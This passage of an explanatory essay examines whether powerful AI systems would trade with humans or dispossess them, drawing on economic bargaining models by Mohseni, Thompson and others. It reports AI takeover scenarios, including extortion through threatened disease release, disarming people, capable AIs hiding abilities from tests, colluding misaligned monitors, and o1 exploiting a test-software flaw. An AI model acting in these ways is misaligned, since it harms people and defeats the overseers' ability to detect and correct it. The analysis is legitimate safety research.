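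The example of an AI with 99 per cent of the world's resources supports this argument, since the less people own, the less an attacker can gain from them. But hunter-gatherers are also a warning, because they once lived on most of the world's habitable land and lost much of it to farmers and herders. The farmers and herders took the land because they wanted it, whether or not its inhabitants had any political power.

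Barnett considers a similar objection, that people might end up like wild animals, which humans often kill as a side effect of clearing forests and building roads. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment:

- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, even if their work adds little to the economy.
- AI systems may develop norms against harming less capable agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than newer systems.
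- People may be able to enhance their own abilities, for example by uploading their minds to computers.

Byrnes doubts that the norms would hold. He argues that most people want to fit in with their culture and will punish those who break its rules, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. AI systems without that motive would follow a rule only if forced to, and the enforcers might break it too. Barnett replies that institutions such as property and contract law spread among humans because they worked, so rational AI systems facing similar problems should adopt similar rules. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to protect one another's property, but a weaker reason to expect them to protect people's, since the systems could agree on rules that left people out.

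Byrnes also objects that a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion. In his example, an AI could double its wealth by releasing a disease, so it offers not to if people pay it the same amount. Both sides prefer the payment to the disease, but the AI can repeat the threat five minutes later and demand more. Byrnes argues that as AI systems came to lose less from war and people had less to offer, the best deal people could get would worsen until it was a painless death in return for not resisting.

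Barnett mainly replies that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, and could at least expect a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view.

### Ants, horses and sunlight

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes a common argument against Barnett's view, that AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. Grace thinks ants could do useful work for people. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses that such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, and ants would be even more useful inside pipes or on the outside of tall buildings. People don't hire ants because they can't tell them what work they want done or what they would pay for it.

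People cannot bargain with ants because they cannot communicate with them. If they could, they might offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, and both sides would gain. Even a creature with no useful skills can sell its cooperation. An AI could talk to people, so if it wanted a valley, it might find it cheaper to pay the inhabitants to move than to kill them.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas at some point people will probably have no such advantage over AI. People may then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Her argument removes one reason to expect trade to fail, but it doesn't show what people could sell to AI.

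Defenders of trade often answer with comparative advantage, which doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if AI is better at every task, there may still be well-paid jobs for most people, because the amount of AI is limited and using it for one task takes it away from another. But Smith allows an exception, as Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. If energy can be turned into computing power, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. The same exception applies to Salib and Goldstein's AI that looks for prime numbers.

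A rough calculation shows how much this exception could matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops store 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive as food, and solar panels turn 20 per cent of it into electricity, the land that feeds one person could instead supply 2,000 watts of electricity. An AI that can use all the energy it gets would then gain by keeping a worker only if that person did more for it than 2,000 watts of additional computing. Comparative advantage still implies that the person could do some work worth paying for, but the wage might not cover the cost of their food.

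Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), makes the same point with horses. After cars arrived, some horses could still do useful work, but that work wasn't always worth the hay they ate, and people sent many of them to slaughter. He adds that, to Europeans, Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect AI to leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose only that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky says Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He might pay $77 for something he wanted,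 but not if someone else sold it for less.

This answers the argument from size, since an AI with no reason to spare people wouldn't do so just because it would lose very little sunlight. But because the loss is so small, even a very weak reason would be enough. If blocking the Earth's sunlight carried even a one in a billion chance of losing everything, perhaps because another AI would retaliate, the AI would do better to leave the gap. The same would be true if it cared about people very slightly.

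### A ruler that lives on what people produce

A strong ruler can end up worse off by ruining its subjects. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this idea to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. If the AI takes everything, people can't or won't produce as much the next year.

Suppose people produce 100 units of goods a year and keep working as long as the AI takes no more than 40. If it takes all 100, production stops. Taking 40 every year is worth more to the AI than taking 100 once if it values next year's goods at more than 60 per cent of this year's.

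People might do better still if they could hold back future production, because an AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet. If people threatened to produce only what they needed to survive, a patient AI would gain by paying them in advance to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from a study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor move to a rival AI's territory, and that the AI cares little about the future.

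In all of these cases, though, the AI gets more from the land with people on it than without them. If it could produce 200 a year there by itself, it would lose 160 a year by taxing people instead of replacing them. A patient AI would then have more reason to take the land, because it would have the extra output for longer. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest while an AI is powerful enough to rob people but can't yet do their work.

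### When exchange is enough

Mohseni asks when a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a stricter test than avoiding war, because each side can count only on its disagreement point (what it would get if bargaining failed), and the other side's threats can push that below what it had before the two met.

In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The other symbols are:

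- κ, the AI's capability, is the amount of its goal that it can produce with one unit of resources.
- θ, its independence, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people's help. It runs from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for complete independence.
- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going.
- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as before AI.
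- b_H is people's payoff before AI.
- γ is what people can make the AI lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity.
- α, the AI's alignment, is the weight it gives to people's payoff. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own goal.

People's payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive their resources are. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff, b_H, was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. If AI makes people's resources ten times as productive, they need only a tenth as much for the same payoff, so x_h is 0.1.

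Suppose the AI doesn't care about people, which means that α is 0. If it keeps everything, it produces κθ. If it gives people enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). Both sides can be better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where max(x̄, x_h) is the larger of the two shares. With x̄ at 0.05 and x_h at 0.1, θ has to be below 0.9. The table shows why, for an AI with κ at 100 that gives people exactly 0.1.

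| Independence (θ) | AI's output if it keeps everything | AI's output if people get 0.1 | Gain to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 | −5 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

Multiplying κ by ten would multiply every output by ten but leave the limit at 0.9. A very capable AI can therefore have good reason to pay people if it still needs them, while a less capable AI may have no good reason to pay them if it doesn't need anyone.

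The model represents comparative advantage as a value of θ below 1, because people then add to what the AI can produce. But with these numbers, the AI gains by giving people the share they need only if they add more than a tenth of its full output.

The condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee that people get one. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives them just enough to keep them working or just enough to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose people would lose half their earlier payoff if bargaining failed, leaving them with 0.316. The share x̄ of 0.05 is worth more to them, 0.393, so the AI gives them that. They end up 38 per cent worse off than before AI, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

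### When people can only threaten

If θ is 1, the AI loses something on every unit of resources it leaves to people. An AI that doesn't care about people then accepts a bargain that restores their earlier position only if γ is greater than x_h. If x_h is 0.1, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. This resembles the earlier limit on what a weaker side can keep, 1 − p + c_A, which becomes c_A when the stronger side is certain to win.

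People's threat to do damage may matter less as the AI grows. Suppose they can always destroy 5 units of the AI's output. They are safe when κ is 10 and γ is 0.5, but not when κ is 100 and γ is 0.05. Mohseni assumes that people's power to do damage doesn't keep up with the AI's growth, but some kinds of damage grow with their target. If people could shut down half the AI's power supply however large the AI became, γ would stay near 0.5.

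People must also be willing to carry out the threat. In Thompson's simplest model, an AI steals if people would lose more by punishing it than they would from the theft. An AI could exploit this by taking a little at a time, so that no single theft was worth punishing.

Another problem with relying on threats is that an AI that only fears what people might do has a reason to disarm them, whereas one that needs their work has a reason to keep them healthy. If the AI found an easy way to protect its power stations, γ would fall, and so would the share it was willing to leave them.

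### How much an AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage of either kind, they keep their earlier position only if the AI cares about them. To leave them the share x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its own output, which it weighs at 1 − α. In return, people get b_H, which it weighs at α. For the exchange to be worthwhile, αb_H has to be greater than (1 − α)κx_h, which means that α must be greater than

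κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

When κ is 10, x_h is 0.1 and b_H is 0.632, κx_h is 1 and the lower limit is 1/1.632, or about 0.61. This limit rises as the AI becomes more capable, and it applies however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would have to care somewhat more, as the last column shows.

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
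|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Mohseni warns that such numbers are meaningful only relative to the units chosen for the two payoffs. If people's payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, b_H would be 6.32, and the minimum at κ = 100 would drop from 0.94 to 0.61, although nothing in the world had changed. A developer therefore could not test a system against a target α of 0.94. He claims only that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as the AI grows more capable, and only if its goals are insatiable.

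### Insatiable goals

Mohseni calls an AI's goals insatiable if an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI, without limit, compared with what it is worth to people at the share x_h. He tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. Of these, 42 per cent required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value did not grow. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but the contrast shows that the required alignment depends heavily on this assumption.

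Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect at least some AI systems to want everything they can get. Companies profit from AI that works hard on difficult problems, so if a system escaped and was content to live on one solar panel, its makers would build another. He cites a hacking test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in which the target failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test's own software to start the target itself and got the answer. He adds that even an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious one to work for it.

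The o1 case is evidence that an AI system can persist at a task it has been given. Such a system doesn't necessarily want unlimited resources once it has finished. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one powerful AI with an unlimited goal, and developers will build many powerful AIs.

Growth could let people live on far fewer resources. If AI raised the productivity of people's resources as fast as its own capability grew, κ and s would rise together and κx_h would stay the same. In the example, the minimum alignment would remain 0.61 however capable the AI became. Mohseni replies that people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far.

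Whether this reply succeeds depends on how many resources the AI has. If it has the Sun's whole output and people need only the Earth's share, x_h is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Even with κ at a million, the minimum alignment is below 0.001 in Mohseni's units. If the AI has not yet left the Earth, people need a much larger share of its resources, because farming alone takes up about a third of the planet's land. People may therefore be in more danger while AI is expanding on Earth than after it has spread through the solar system.

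### How fast leverage falls

Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it grows more capable, but acknowledges that this may not happen, for example if new tasks for people keep appearing. He thinks AI would no longer need people if it could do all human work and robots could supply everything computing needs.

Biology and farming offer some evidence of what happens when one party no longer needs another. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria for energy. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Neither case involved negotiation, so they are weak evidence about partners who can bargain in advance.

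If AIs treat people well because they depend on them, that treatment is poor evidence of lasting safety. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI rulers win a global war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. Once the economy can run without people, the rulers begin to use them and other living things as fuel and building material.

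People who foresaw losing their leverage could stop AI development while they still had the power, just as the declining side in Powell's model acts while it still can. But they would have to know when they were about to lose it. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding takes little effort and usually works, then every highly capable AI hides its ability, including those that care about people. Tests would then be least informative when people were close to losing their leverage.

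### One AI or many

Several competing AI systems might treat people better than a single one would. Thompson argues that an AI that robbed the people in its territory too heavily would drive them to a rival and lose the future income they would have provided. In Mohseni's model, competition can raise people's share to as much as 1 − θ, the full value of what they contribute. If θ is 0.7, they could get up to 0.3. If θ is 1, they would get nothing however many systems compete, because they contribute nothing and no system gains by winning them over.

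Competition among people can also hurt them. If several groups could each supply what the AI needs, it can get them to underbid each other until the group it hires is no better off than without a deal. To keep their leverage, the groups would have to bargain together or control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

Rivalry between AI systems also wouldn't necessarily prevent them from cooperating against people. Byrnes expects systems that don't care about people to agree to take what people have and share it. They would have to trust one another to divide the gains, and each might fear being the next victim, but he thinks sufficiently capable systems could solve that problem.

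Even if most AI systems cared about people, selection might favour those that didn't. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned ones leave a tenth of theirs to people. A misaligned system keeps that tenth, so it grows faster unless it expects to lose more than a tenth in penalties. If monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned systems and confiscate half the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is 15 per cent, and the aligned systems grow faster. If better concealment cuts detection to 15 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 per cent, and the misaligned systems gradually outgrow the aligned ones.

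The danger is greater if AI systems do the monitoring and misaligned monitors don't report one another. At the original 30 per cent detection rate, the aligned systems still win as long as less than a third of the population is misaligned. Above a third, there are too few honest monitors to restrain the misaligned systems.

### Losing without a war

An AI might not have to take anything by force. Suppose electricity sells for 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. In the earlier example, the land that feeds one person could instead supply 2,000 watts, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day, worth $4.80. If AI companies will pay that much to use the land, farmers will grow food on it only if a person's daily food sells for at least $4.80. Now suppose $1 of computing can do a day's human work, so no employer pays more than $1 for it. A worker with no other income can't afford to eat, even though nobody has attacked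 anyone or broken a contract.

Cheaper electricity would lower the rent, but it could also reduce the wage by making computing cheaper. The worker ends up better off only if the price of food falls faster than the price of the computing that replaces human work.

People who own land or shares in AI companies could do very well from the same change. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, protected by laws that AI systems also accept. But many people own little, and they could lose even if people gain on average. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. When the AI is only half independent, everyone else needs it to have an alignment of at least 0.81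 to stay better off. Mohseni attributes this gap to his assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed.

If AIs outbid people for resources, that isn't war in the sense used here, because nobody uses force to settle who gets what. It is also harder to deter than an attack, because people can threaten to retaliate against an attack, while a high bid for farmland could hurt tenants but benefits the owner, who has a reason to accept it.

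Governments could reserve land for food, tax the energy that AI uses or give every citizen a share of the income from AI. These laws would protect people as long as someone enforced them. Mohseni recommends securing commitments from AI while people can still halt the move to independent systems, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.
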